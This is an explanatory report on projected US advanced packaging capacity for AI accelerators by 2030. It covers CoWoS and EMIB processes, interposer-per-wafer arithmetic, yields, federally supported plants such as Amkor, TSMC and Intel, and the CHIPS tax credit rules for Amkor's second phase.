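# Projected US advanced packaging capacity for AI accelerators by 2030

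## What is advanced packaging, and why do AI accelerators need it?

Advanced packaging is a family of manufacturing methods for joining several chips into one component, with far finer and more numerous connections than an ordinary chip package or circuit board allows. A chip begins as a die, a small rectangle of silicon cut from a finished wafer. For decades, packaging mostly meant putting one die in a protective case and wiring it to the outside. AI accelerators, the data-centre processors that train and run AI models, need more than this. An Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU combines large processor dies with stacks of memory, which work as a single processor only because of the wiring a packaging plant puts between them.

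Most of this work takes place in Taiwan, largely at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes most of the processor dies. The US government is helping to pay for packaging plants in the United States. The number of accelerators those plants could finish by 2030 depends partly on their size and partly on which packaging steps they perform, because many advanced packaging plants don't perform the steps that accelerators need.

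Designers set several dies side by side to get more computing than fits on one, because lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon, limits die size. A lithography tool exposes at most about 858 square millimetres at once, an area known as the reticle limit, and an ordinary die cannot be larger. The memory also has to sit close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips with vertical connections running through it. Its speed comes from more than a thousand data lines working in parallel, too many for a circuit board to carry in the space available.

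The parts come from different companies. A fab, usually TSMC's, makes the processor dies. TSMC lists Micron, Samsung and SK hynix as packaging partners for memory, and Ibiden, Toppan and Unimicron for substrates. Substrates are the small multilayer boards that form the base of the package and connect it to the server's circuit board.

### CoWoS, step by step

The usual way to combine these parts is Chip on Wafer on Substrate (CoWoS), a TSMC process that Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap* calls the de facto standard for AI processors with HBM. Engineers class it as 2.5D packaging because the dies lie side by side on an interposer, a thin wiring layer between them and the substrate. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the clearest public explanation of the process. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on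 2.5D System in Package*, by Hu, Liang and colleagues at TSMC, gives a shorter explanation that agrees with it.

The process starts with the interposer, which in the original version, CoWoS-S, is a piece of silicon with wiring but no transistors. The fab etches deep, narrow holes into a blank wafer and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias will later carry power and signals vertically. The fab then builds several layers of horizontal copper wiring on top of them and finishes with tiny copper pillars capped with solder. This work is much more like ordinary chipmaking than assembly, which is why, according to Patel and colleagues, companies that only package chips have to buy their interposers from a foundry (a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs) such as UMC. More foundry supply is coming. *Inside VSMC's Singapore fab* (Ho, 2026) describes a TSMC-backed plant whose products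 include silicon interposers.

In the next step, called chip-on-wafer, bonding machines set the processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the interposer, which is still a whole wafer. The connections are 30 to 60 micrometres apart, and an oven melts the solder to attach the dies and stacks. Resin fills the gaps under the dies and then encases them. The plant then turns the wafer over and grinds it to about 100 micrometres thick, which exposes the buried ends of the copper vias.

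The packaging plant uses only dies that have already passed a test, because it cannot recover good dies from a bad assembly. DIGITIMES's *Chinese manufacturers to benefit from CoWoS-like structures and TSMC order surplus* notes that low packaging yield also wastes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A new plant with mediocre yield can therefore cost its customers much more than the price of the packaging, which gives them a strong reason to stay with a plant that already has good yield.

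In the on-substrate step, the plant adds larger solder bumps to the underside, cuts the wafer into modules that each hold the dies for one accelerator, and bonds each module to a substrate. Finally, it attaches a lid or a stiffening ring.

Chips are tested at several points. Intel's *Semiconductor Chip Packaging* lists electrical tests of each die before and after the wafer is cut, followed by burn-in, a final test and a system-level test in realistic conditions. Burn-in runs the part under heat and load to expose early failures. A shortage of testers alone can hold up output. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in July 2026 that testers were in short supply and that the company was having to spend more on them (transcript of *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

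The hardest part to scale has been the silicon interposer. An interposer larger than a reticle has to be printed in adjoining exposures that are stitched together. Hu and colleagues report that TSMC used four masks to reach about 2,500 square millimetres this way, which they count as three reticles of 830 square millimetres each. Beyond that size, printing slows, errors at the seams become harder to control, a single defect ruins a larger interposer, and fewer interposers fit on a wafer.

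CoWoS-L replaces the single silicon slab of CoWoS-S with several small silicon pieces set in moulding compound. These carry the dense wiring between neighbouring dies, and coarser layers above and below carry the rest. TSMC's *CoWoS®* recommends CoWoS-S only up to 3.3 reticles and dates volume production of CoWoS-L to 2024. Another version, CoWoS-R, uses an interposer of polymer and copper. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's third-quarter call, reports that by October 2026 the company had five-reticle packages in production and was working on packages of nine and fourteen reticles. Larger packages mean fewer accelerators from each wafer. The research firm TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the mainstream choice for AI chips through 2028, as I-Connect007 reported in September 2026.

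### Which steps TSMC contracts out

Companies that package and test chips for others are called outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies, or OSATs. The most important here are the Taiwanese company ASE, its Taiwanese affiliate SPIL, and the American company Amkor. TSMC has long licensed them to do the on-substrate step but has contracted out only limited volumes of chip-on-wafer work, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026). Profit margins partly explain this split. An earlier TrendForce report described the on-substrate step as the lower-margin part of the process, while TSMC kept the more demanding chip-on-wafer step for itself.

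This division matters for any count of capacity. A contractor that does only the on-substrate step can finish no more accelerators than TSMC supplies modules for. In late 2023, AnandTech's *TSMC* noted that two OSATs were already certified for final CoWoS assembly, but that the shortage continued because TSMC's own capacity was the bottleneck. An American plant limited to the same step would also depend on outside modules, which for now would most likely come from Taiwan.

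TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet ETNews, reported in August 2026 that TSMC had decided to send much more chip-on-wafer work to OSATs, including ASE, and that the OSATs were ordering equipment for it. Chipmakers such as AMD reportedly want to go further and have TSMC ship its processor wafers straight to ASE or SPIL, which would do the whole CoWoS sequence on their own lines. Both reports rest on unnamed sources. AnandTech pointed out that OSATs use the same tools as TSMC but a different process flow, and that the electrical specifications can differ slightly. A customer therefore probably cannot move a finished design from one to the other without further engineering.

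The planned arrangement in Arizona is broader. TSMC (2024) announced that it would buy turnkey packaging and test services from Amkor's planned plant in Peoria, meaning Amkor would handle the whole job. *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that the two companies have since signed a ten-year agreement.

### EMIB and 3D stacking

Intel's alternative to CoWoS, the Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB), replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges, set in cavities in the substrate only where two dies need to exchange data. Glue holds each bridge in place, and further layers of insulation and metal go on top. The dies then attach directly to the substrate, with tightly spaced bumps over the bridges and more widely spaced ones elsewhere. According to Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging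 interconnect technology* (2025), the rest of the assembly is standard, and yields match those of a conventional package of equal complexity. The yield claim is Intel's own, but the company has made EMIB parts in high volume since 2017.

A newer variant, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. HBM needs these connections for clean power delivery. They also make it easier to convert a design from another packaging process, which makes EMIB-T a plausible alternative for customers who cannot get enough CoWoS.

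Intel argues that ever larger silicon interposers become uneconomic, while small silicon bridges do not (summarised in Converge Digest, 2026). The argument is self-interested, but TSMC's engineers reached much the same conclusion when they designed CoWoS-L, which also uses small pieces of silicon in place of one large one. The main difference is that CoWoS-L embeds the pieces in an interposer that TSMC builds on a wafer, whereas EMIB embeds them in the substrate, which shifts much of the difficulty to the substrate maker. This difference also makes EMIB capacity hard to compare with CoWoS capacity, which the industry counts in interposer wafers per month.

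When asked about EMIB-T on the July 2026 call, Wei said the technology looked good "according to the newspaper" and that he hoped it would take some of the load off TSMC, whose main business is wafers. His remarks are better evidence that packaging is in short supply than that EMIB-T works well.

3D packaging stacks dies on top of one another, which allows denser connections between them. AMD's MI300 accelerators use TSMC's version, System on Integrated Chips (SoIC). SoIC connections can be less than 10 micrometres apart, compared with 30 or more for the bumps in CoWoS, and TSMC designs the finished stack to go into a CoWoS package like a single ordinary chip. According to figures from the chip designer Broadcom, reported by Tom's Hardware, stacked dies can exchange about 14,000 signals per square millimetre when their wired faces meet directly, compared with 1,500 in the older arrangement,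 which routes signals through the body of the lower die. The bonding needs the precision of a leading-edge fab, so TSMC classes SoIC with its front-end technologies, separately from CoWoS.

Foveros is Intel's name for several of its stacking processes. Foveros Direct is true 3D packaging, which stacks dies with copper-to-copper bonds. Foveros-S is a 2.5D process with a silicon interposer, which Intel recommends for personal computers. Intel also combines Foveros stacks with EMIB bridges in one package, which it calls EMIB 3.5D. Its Data Center GPU Max combined 47 active dies this way. In accelerators, 3D stacking generally comes before the 2.5D step rather than replacing it, because the HBM still has to sit next to the processor. Accelerator packaging capacity is therefore best measured by counting 2.5D lines.

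### Advanced packaging that cannot make accelerators

A company can accurately describe a plant as advanced packaging even if none of its lines can finish an AI accelerator. The most common example is fan-out packaging for phone chips, in which the plant embeds the die in resin and builds wiring outward from it, without a separate interposer. TSMC calls its version Integrated Fan-Out, or InFO. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, describes InFO as a chip-first process suited to smaller designs and CoWoS as a chip-last process suited to very high performance. In a chip-last process, the plant can discard a faulty interposer before attaching anything expensive to it, while a wiring fault in a chip-first process means losing the die too. The 2024 agreement between TSMC and Amkor lists both InFO and CoWoS as candidates for Arizona, and the two companies will decide jointly which to use.

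HBM stacking is also advanced packaging, and it is demanding work, but it produces memory stacks, which are only one component of an accelerator. A plant that makes HBM does not assemble accelerators.

Wafer bumping, which plates solder bumps onto a finished wafer, is one step in the CoWoS process. Many firms offer it along with flip-chip assembly, which mounts dies face-down on those bumps, but far fewer work with finely spaced bumps. According to SemiAnalysis, only TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Amkor and ASE do flip-chip work for advanced logic packages in very high volume.

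These kinds of work share some equipment, such as plating baths, lithography tools, moulding presses, grinders and bonders, so a fan-out or bumping plant already has some of what it needs for 2.5D packaging. It would still need a supply of interposers or bridge substrates, bonders that can place many expensive dies on one large module with very few failures, testers for large, hot packages, and each customer's approval.

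Even a line with all of these may be packaging something other than accelerators. TSMC's CoWoS lines are full and serve accelerator customers first, so orders for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors in data centres, are moving to "CoWoS-like" lines at ASE, SPIL and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). 2.5D capacity at an OSAT is therefore only potential accelerator capacity.

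"Frontier AI chip" has no standard definition. In this report, it means a data-centre accelerator for training or running large AI models that joins leading-edge processor dies to HBM in a 2.5D package, using CoWoS, EMIB or a close equivalent. One finished package counts as one chip, however many dies it holds. Server CPUs, network switches and PC processors do not count, even when they are made on the same line.

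Demand for CoWoS has outrun TSMC's expansion since the generative AI boom began in late 2022, which has limited the supply of these chips. Wei said in July 2026 that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Most of that capacity is in Taiwan, and some of the wafers TSMC makes in Arizona still have to go there for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter digest of a Taiwanese press report. Packaging is no longer the only constraint. Chen (2026) found in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC's most advanced wafers were also in short supply, so a new packaging plant adds accelerators only if it can also get the dies.

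## How many accelerators can one packaging wafer yield?

Analysts give packaging capacity in wafers per month (wpm), while buyers of AI hardware count accelerators. One formula connects the two:

accelerators per year = wpm × 12 × packages per wafer × yield × utilisation

A packaging wafer is the 300 mm disc that carries the interposers. The processor dies come from different wafers. Packages per wafer is the number of interposers that fit on the disc, and yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Utilisation is the share of a line's nominal capacity that goes into accelerators, with the rest idle or used to package other products. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates AI's share of the world's chip supply, uses the same relation in reverse, dividing the number of accelerators by packages per wafer and by yield to find how many wafers they consumed.

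The annual output of a plant that is still growing depends on its average wpm over the year. A plant that climbs steadily from nothing to 10,000 wpm between January and December makes half as much that year as it would in a full year at 10,000 wpm. Epoch AI assumes that a finished accelerator is sold about eight weeks after its chip enters the packaging line.

### Fitting interposers on a round wafer

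Interposer size matters far more than yield or utilisation. The interposer under Nvidia's B200 and AMD's MI300X covers up to 3.3 reticles, or 2,831 square millimetres, according to 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors with 40X the performance*. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to 25 of these interposers, but fewer fit because cutting rectangles from a round wafer wastes a good deal of silicon at the edge.

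The table below shows how many square interposers fit on a wafer at four sizes, assuming an unusable rim of 3 mm and no gaps for the saw. The count for a straight grid is safer, because a saw normally cuts right across the wafer. Staggering the rows sometimes makes room for one more interposer but complicates the cutting.

| Interposer size | Area (mm²) | Usual approximation | Straight grid | Staggered rows | Share of wafer used (straight grid) |
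|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,831 | 12.4 | 16 | 17 | 64% |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 | 5.3 | 9 | 10 | 60% |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,151 | 1.3 | 5 | 5 | 58% |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 | −0.2 | 2 | 3 | 34% |

The third column comes from a formula that chip engineers often use to estimate dies per wafer, πd²/4S − πd/√(2S), where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the partial dies around the rim. The formula works well for an ordinary processor die, giving about 63 for the 814 mm² die in Nvidia's H100. But the second term assumes that dies are small compared with the wafer, and a 14-reticle interposer is more than a third as wide as the wafer. At that size the second term exceeds the first, so the formula gives a negative number of interposers. The only reliable method for interposers this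 large is to draw the rectangles and count them.

Real interposers are rarely square and need some space between them, so the counts could be off by one or two and are probably too high. TrendForce's *Rapidus Scales Up Advanced Packaging, Targets 8-Reticle Interposers With 600mm Panels* (2026) reports that Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker, counts four eight-reticle interposers per 300 mm wafer. Fitting squares of the same area gives at least five.

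### Checking the counts against real products

Nvidia's Hopper generation used small packages. The H100 has one processor die surrounded by six memory positions, according to SemiAnalysis. If each HBM stack takes up 11 × 11 mm, Epoch AI's standard footprint, the silicon totals about 1,540 square millimetres. With a tenth added for the gaps between dies, a wafer yields about 29 packages.

Blackwell, the next generation, joins two processor dies of nearly full reticle size to eight HBM stacks, according to the teardown in TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). Each Blackwell takes up 3.3 reticles, so 16 fit on a wafer. Its successor, Rubin, also has two processor dies but needs about four reticles, according to Notebookcheck, so 12 fit.

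Bank forecasts that give both wafers and chips offer an indirect check. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and to ship 5.4 million chips, 2.4 million of them Rubins, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). That is about nine chips per wafer, or between ten and eleven counting only the 510,000 wafers that the bank expected from TSMC, mainly for Rubin. If the other 3 million chips were Blackwells, the geometric estimate would be about 14. Part of the gap probably comes from other Nvidia products on the same wafers, such as the Vera CPU, and from wafers that enter the line late in the year and ship in the next one.

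Google's TPUs come closer to the geometric count. JPMorgan forecast 3.7 million TPUs for 2026 from 248,000 wafers allocated to Google's partners Broadcom and MediaTek, according to Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026). That is about 15 per wafer. The bank says all of them use CoWoS-S, which TSMC recommends only up to 3.3 reticles, so we would expect about 16 per wafer. The true number is higher if some of Broadcom's wafers carry chips for other customers, as Epoch AI points out they may in discussing JPMorgan's earlier figures. For 2027, the same forecast implies only about 12 TPUs per wafer.

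Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, was planned as a much larger package, with four processor dies and 16 memory stacks. Nvidia has reportedly dropped that design for a two-die, eight-stack one because of manufacturing concerns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. In April 2026, TrendForce had also relayed a report that foundry planning still centred on two dies. The four-die version would have needed an interposer roughly twice the size of Rubin's, and only four or five would have fitted on a wafer. The two-die version should yield close to Rubin's 12 per wafer.

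### Larger packages mean fewer accelerators

TSMC's 9.5-reticle package is due in 2027, and TrendForce reported in 2025 that it would hold 12 or more HBM stacks. TSMC (2026) announced in April that it would start making a 14-reticle package in 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 HBM stacks. For 2029, TSMC plans a CoWoS package with 24 HBM stacks, according to Focus Taiwan, and a 40-reticle system that takes up most of a wafer.

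These are the dates when each size first enters production, and customers may take years to adopt it or never do so. Rubin Ultra and AMD's MI450 are both signs that customers are cautious. JPMorgan listed the MI450's extremely large package among the reasons the chip might be delayed into 2027.

If packages grow as planned, a plant with a fixed number of wafers per month will finish far fewer accelerators. The next table shows how output from the same number of wafers changes, before any losses.

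| Package | Packages per wafer | Processor dies per package | Processor dies per wafer | Packages a year from 10,000 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | about 29 | 1 | about 29 | 3.5 million |
| Blackwell, 3.3 reticles | 16 | 2 | 32 | 1.9 million |
| Rubin, about 4 reticles | 12 | 2 | 24 | 1.4 million |
| TSMC's 14-reticle design | 2 | about 10 | about 20 | 0.24 million |

The number of packages falls by more than 90% from the first row to the last, but the number of processor dies falls by only about a third. Most of the drop in packages therefore comes from counting more processor dies as one accelerator. The rest is a real loss, caused by wasted silicon at the wafer's edge and the growing share of each package that goes to memory.

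Computing power per wafer can still rise because dies improve and designers can stack them. TSMC expects a package in 2029 to hold 48 times as many compute transistors as a high-end one in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. If the 2024 package measured 3.3 reticles and only two of the 2029 packages fit on a wafer, each wafer would carry about six times as many compute transistors as in 2024.

The difference between packages and dies also causes confusion in forecasts. SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia planned to count each die as a GPU from Rubin onwards, so a rack with 72 packages would be called NVL144. A GPU forecast that counts dies this way is twice as large as one that counts packages.

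### Panels and EMIB

TSMC is developing Chip on Panel on Substrate (CoPoS), which wastes less silicon by building packages on rectangular panels instead of round wafers. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a "round-to-square" design meant to relieve limits on cost and capacity. In Rapidus's comparison for an eight-reticle interposer, a 300 mm wafer holds four interposers, a 300 × 300 mm panel nine, a 510 × 515 mm panel 36 and a 600 × 600 mm panel 49. The four interposers cover only 38% of the wafer, against about 90% coverage for either large panel. Rapidus has a stake in panels, but the arithmetic holds because a grid of near-square pieces leaves less unused area on a large square than on a small circle.

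Panel-based packaging is unlikely to matter much by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* places CoPoS, TSMC's version of it, in the 2030s, so wafers per month will probably remain the right unit for TSMC's plants until then.

Wafers are already the wrong unit for Intel's EMIB, because Intel cuts the substrates from large rectangular panels. In *Intel Foundry's Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry*, Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, explains that Intel makes small bridges on a wafer and then embeds them in the panels. The bridges use about 90% of the wafer's area because small pieces fit neatly even near the edge. He says designs with full interposers can use as little as 60% of a wafer once packages exceed eight reticles. Intel competes with those designs, but the geometric estimates in this section are slightly lower than his figure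 at 9.5 reticles and much lower at 14.

A rough calculation shows that a wafer count would be a misleading measure of EMIB capacity. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes an Intel test package with a bridge of 3 × 18 mm. With 90% of its area used, a wafer would yield almost 1,200 bridges of that size. An EMIB-T package of more than eight reticles needs upwards of 20 bridges, according to TrendForce's *Intel’s EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026). One wafer could therefore supply bridges for nearly 60 packages, whereas one CoWoS wafer carries about five packages of similar size, so bridge wafers do not limit an EMIB plant's output.

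Substrate panels and assembly are more likely to set the limit, so EMIB capacity is meaningful only when measured in finished packages or substrate area. The package in TrendForce's account measures 120 × 120 mm. Ahmad and colleagues also saw a quarter-panel test package of 240 × 240 mm, four times that area, so a full panel would give about 16 packages. Large panels have their own problems, though, and the quarter-panel sample was badly warped.

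### Yield, utilisation and a common measure

Jun He, TSMC's head of advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages for several AI customers were yielding consistently above 98%, and as much as 99% in some cases, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). TSMC has an incentive to report high yields, but the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo had earlier given a target of about 98% for the same packages. Epoch AI estimates that the older CoWoS-S yields 95–99%, and assumes that CoWoS-L yields were still somewhat lower in 2025. Intel's EMIB-T reportedly yields about 90%.

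In the formula, a drop in packaging yield from 98% to 90% reduces output by only 8%. The bigger loss is the parts scrapped with each failed package. Epoch AI estimates that HBM made up 60% of the leading designers' spending on accelerator components in 2025, compared with 16% for CoWoS packaging.

Utilisation is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. The share fell from 99% in the first quarter, when packaging was scarcest, to between 83% and 86% afterwards, as TSMC added lines faster than those four companies filled them. The remainder includes other designers' chips, idle capacity and errors in the estimate, so the share is only a rough guide to utilisation. A rate of 85% seems reasonable for a plant that is still expanding.

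Comparing plants requires a common package size. The most useful is 5.5 reticles, at ten packages per wafer. TSMC already makes this size in volume, and it falls between today's Blackwell packages and the much larger ones on the roadmap. Geometrically, nine or ten fit on a wafer, and Morgan Stanley's forecast for Nvidia implies nine to eleven per wafer for a mix of smaller packages. With a yield of 98% and utilisation of 85%, the formula gives about 1 million accelerators a year for every 10,000 wafers per month of capacity.

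The yield figure is TSMC's, so a new plant would probably have a lower yield at first. Package size could affect output much more. The same plant would finish about 1.6 million accelerators a year with packages of 3.3 reticles, half a million at 9.5 reticles, and about 200,000 at 14.

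## Which US packaging plants have federal support?

Three companies have some form of federal support and existing or planned US plants that could package AI accelerators by 2030: Amkor (Peoria, Arizona), TSMC (Phoenix, Arizona), and Intel (Rio Rancho, New Mexico). How much of their capacity counts as federally supported depends on how directly the money must fund the packaging plant.

Most of the support comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Under the Act, the Department of Commerce makes grants, which it calls direct funding, and sometimes offers loans. The Act also created an investment tax credit that returns part of the cost of a new chip plant to its owner, in cash if the owner prefers. Congress raised the credit from 25% to 35% of eligible costs in 2025. Intel is a special case because the government now owns shares in the company.

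A packaging plant has federal support in the narrow sense if the Commerce Department made a CHIPS award for that plant. Under a broader definition, a plant also qualifies if its owner has a CHIPS award for something else or if the plant receives the tax credit. Nearly every large project meets this broader definition. By December 2024, all five major leading-edge chip companies had CHIPS awards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. The tax credit does not require an award, and the final rules from the IRS (2024) define packaging broadly, including 2.5D, 3D, flip-chip and fan-out work.

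Many of the supported projects will never finish an accelerator, so each has to pass a further test: can it join processor dies to HBM in volume by 2030? Official descriptions are little help. Reuters' *US finalizes up to $6.75 billion in chips awards* (2024) described Amkor's plant as set to be the largest of its kind in the country, while NIST's *Intel Corporation (New Mexico)* gives much the same distinction to Intel's. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the CHIPS programme.)

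| Project | Federal support | Work | Production start | Joins dies to HBM in volume by 2030? | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 1 | Grant of up to $407 million; tax credit | 2.5D packaging and test | Early 2028 | Yes | Narrow |
| Amkor, Arizona, phase 2 | Probably the tax credit | Same campus, more capacity | After completion at the end of 2029 | Yes, but late | Wide |
| Intel, New Mexico | $500 million award, now part of a wider equity deal | EMIB and Foveros | January 2024 | Yes | Narrow |
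| TSMC, Arizona packaging | Award for TSMC's fabs; possible tax credit | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Planned for the late 2020s | Yes, if on time | Wide |
| SK hynix, Indiana | Grant of up to $458 million; loan of up to $500 million | HBM stacking, research | Second half of 2028 | No | Narrow |
| Micron, HBM packaging | Award for Micron's fabs | HBM stacking | Unclear | No | Wide |
| Samsung, Texas | Award for fabs only | Packaging dropped from the award | None under the award | No | Wide, if revived |
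| Substrate and pilot projects | Research awards | Materials, prototypes | Varies | No | Narrow, but not production plants |

### The plants that could package accelerators

Amkor's first phase is the clearest case of federal support. NIST's summary of the final award, *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, lists 2.5D packaging as the plant's main technology and describes it as the final step in making GPUs and other AI chips. The award remains an ordinary grant of up to $407 million. The preliminary terms NIST announced also included about $200 million in proposed loans, but the final summary lists only the grant.

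Amkor's project has grown since the federal award, but the grant has not. In December 2024, NIST said the money would support an investment of about $2 billion. By October 2025 Amkor was planning a $7 billion campus in two phases, and in September 2026 it raised the figure to about $12 billion. Phase 1 will have 33,000 square metres of cleanroom, and phase 2 will add another 60,000. Phase 1 most closely matches the plant in the original award, so it counts as federally supported in the narrow sense, while phase 2 counts only in the wide sense.

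The production date has also slipped slightly, from the end of 2027 in the award summary to early 2028 in Arizona Commerce Authority's *Amkor Technology Breaks Ground on New Semiconductor Advanced Packaging and Test Campus* (2025).

Intel's New Mexico site is already running. In November 2024, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion, including $500 million to convert two existing fabs in Rio Rancho to advanced packaging. One of them, Fab 9, had opened that January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly in talks with Google and Amazon over advanced packaging* (2026). The site handles both EMIB and Foveros, and EMIB can join processor dies to HBM, so the plant can package AI accelerators. It is unclear whether Intel has enough accelerator customers to fill it.

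The legal form of Intel's support changed in August 2025, when the government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was CHIPS money that Intel had not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a military chip programme called Secure Enclave. Intel had already received $2.2 billion of its CHIPS award as grants. NIST's *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, the official list, still describes the New Mexico money as direct funding, which is out of date as a description of Intel's overall support. No part of the government's stake is tied specifically to the Rio Rancho plant, but the plant still counts as federally supported in the narrow sense that the Commerce Department made the original award for it.

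TSMC's award, unlike Intel's, is still a grant but does not cover packaging. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for three fabs in Phoenix. TSMC did not announce two packaging plants there until March 2025, as part of a larger expansion. The packaging plants therefore count as federally supported only in the wide sense, although they could end up packaging more accelerators than some plants that count in the narrow sense.

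### Projects that add no accelerator capacity

SK hynix has a larger packaging grant than Amkor, for a $3.87 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana. NIST describes the plant as a back-end line for HBM with a research facility alongside. The plant fails the test because it will make only memory stacks. It could pass if SK hynix added a 2.5D production line, but research equipment alone would not be enough. Micron fails for the same reason. It has CHIPS awards for memory fabs and said in 2025 that it would bring HBM packaging to the United States.

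Samsung's preliminary award included advanced packaging, but its final award does not. In April 2024, NIST announced proposed funding of up to $6.4 billion for a cluster in Central Texas that would include advanced packaging in Taylor. Samsung then reduced its investment plans, and the final award in December was $4.745 billion. According to NIST, it covers two leading-edge fabs, a research fab and the expansion of an existing site. Samsung could still build a packaging plant in Taylor without this funding, and the plant would then count in the wide sense.

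Several smaller awards support research into packaging materials and methods. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced $100 million for Absolics in Georgia to develop glass-core substrates and $100 million for Applied Materials in California to develop silicon-core ones. Better substrates could help packaging plants, including those that use EMIB, but a substrate factory doesn't attach dies. IMPO's *Department of Commerce Announces $1.4B to Support Semiconductor Advanced Packaging* describes two more projects in Arizona. Arizona State University is studying packaging on 300 mm wafers and 600 mm panels, and Natcast, a nonprofit set up to run federal chip research, was to receive $1.1 billion for a pilot line in Tempe. The Commerce Department took back Natcast's funding in August 2025. Even if someone else builds the pilot line, it would be used to develop processes, not to make products in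 volume.

SpaceX and Tesla are possible newcomers. SpaceX is using a Texas state grant to expand a chip packaging plant in Bastrop for its satellite internet service, Starlink. The two companies have also proposed Terafab, a much larger complex that would combine chipmaking and packaging. It is too early to count on Terafab for any accelerator capacity by 2030.

### Can Amkor's second phase still get the tax credit?

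The tax credit covers only projects whose construction begins by 31 December 2026. Amkor expects to start phase 2, which includes nearly two-thirds of the campus's planned cleanroom, in late 2027. Phase 2 might still qualify, because the tax rules allow a company to treat several buildings as one project with a single start date.

The test has two parts. One taxpayer must own the buildings at some point during construction, and at least two of seven factors must apply. The factors in the IRS rules are:

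- ownership by a single legal entity
- adjoining land
- a common supply contract or other relevant contract
- a shared electricity or water supply
- common environmental or other permits
- a single master construction contract
- common financing

Amkor's two phases share a 170-acre campus, which almost certainly satisfies the land factor. Common ownership would be the second factor if Amkor Technology Arizona, the subsidiary receiving the CHIPS award, owns both phases. Even if Amkor put phase 2 in another subsidiary, the rules would treat the two subsidiaries as one taxpayer because they are under common control. A shared water supply or permit would also be enough for the second factor.

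Amkor also says that it designed the campus from the start as a multi-phase project, but this carries little weight under the rules. During the drafting, companies asked the Treasury to count a "single master construction plan" as a factor, and it refused because planning does not show that construction has begun. The relevant factors are how Amkor owns, connects and pays for the buildings.

For tax purposes, construction begins with physical work of a significant nature, such as digging or pouring foundations. A groundbreaking ceremony or site clearance is not enough. Amkor broke ground in October 2025, and its chief executive, Kevin Engel, told analysts in February 2026 that phase 1 construction was under way (LSEG, *Q4 2025 Amkor Technology Inc Earnings Call*, 2026). The building is due to be finished in mid-2027, so its foundations almost certainly meet the deadline.

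The owner must also keep construction going. The IRS assumes it has if the property enters service within ten calendar years after the year work began. If Amkor's work began in 2025, it has until the end of 2035, six years after phase 2 is due to be finished, so the gap of a few months between finishing the first building and starting the next should not matter.

The law firm McDermott Will & Emery reads the rules the same way. Its guide, *Semiconductor Industry Receives Tax Credit Guidance*, explains that a company can more easily tie property finished after 2026 back to a project that began before the deadline. Amkor seems to have planned on this basis. In March 2026 its chief financial officer, Megan Faust, said the campus, then priced at $7 billion, could bring about $2.8 billion in government support, MarketBeat reported. A 35% credit on the whole $7 billion, plus the grant, comes to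 $2.86 billion, while a credit on phase 1 alone would leave the total well short of Faust's figure.

Phase 2 can therefore probably qualify, but Amkor can't get formal confirmation in advance. The IRS does not issue private rulings on when construction began, and it decides whether several buildings form a single project only in the tax year when the last of them enters service, which for Amkor will be 2029 at the earliest. The company could protect itself by meeting the deadline for phase 2 separately. If phase 1 still costs about $3.5 billion, phase 2 will cost around $8.5 billion, and spending 5% of that (about $425 million) by the end of 2026 would count as starting construction. Significant work on custom equipment under a binding contract by then would also count.

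If Phase 2 qualifies, the credit could be worth up to $3 billion, though somewhat less in practice because it excludes offices and some other parts of a site. Phase 2 counts as federally supported in the wide sense even without the credit, because Amkor has a CHIPS award. But Amkor would then be building it with little or no direct federal money.

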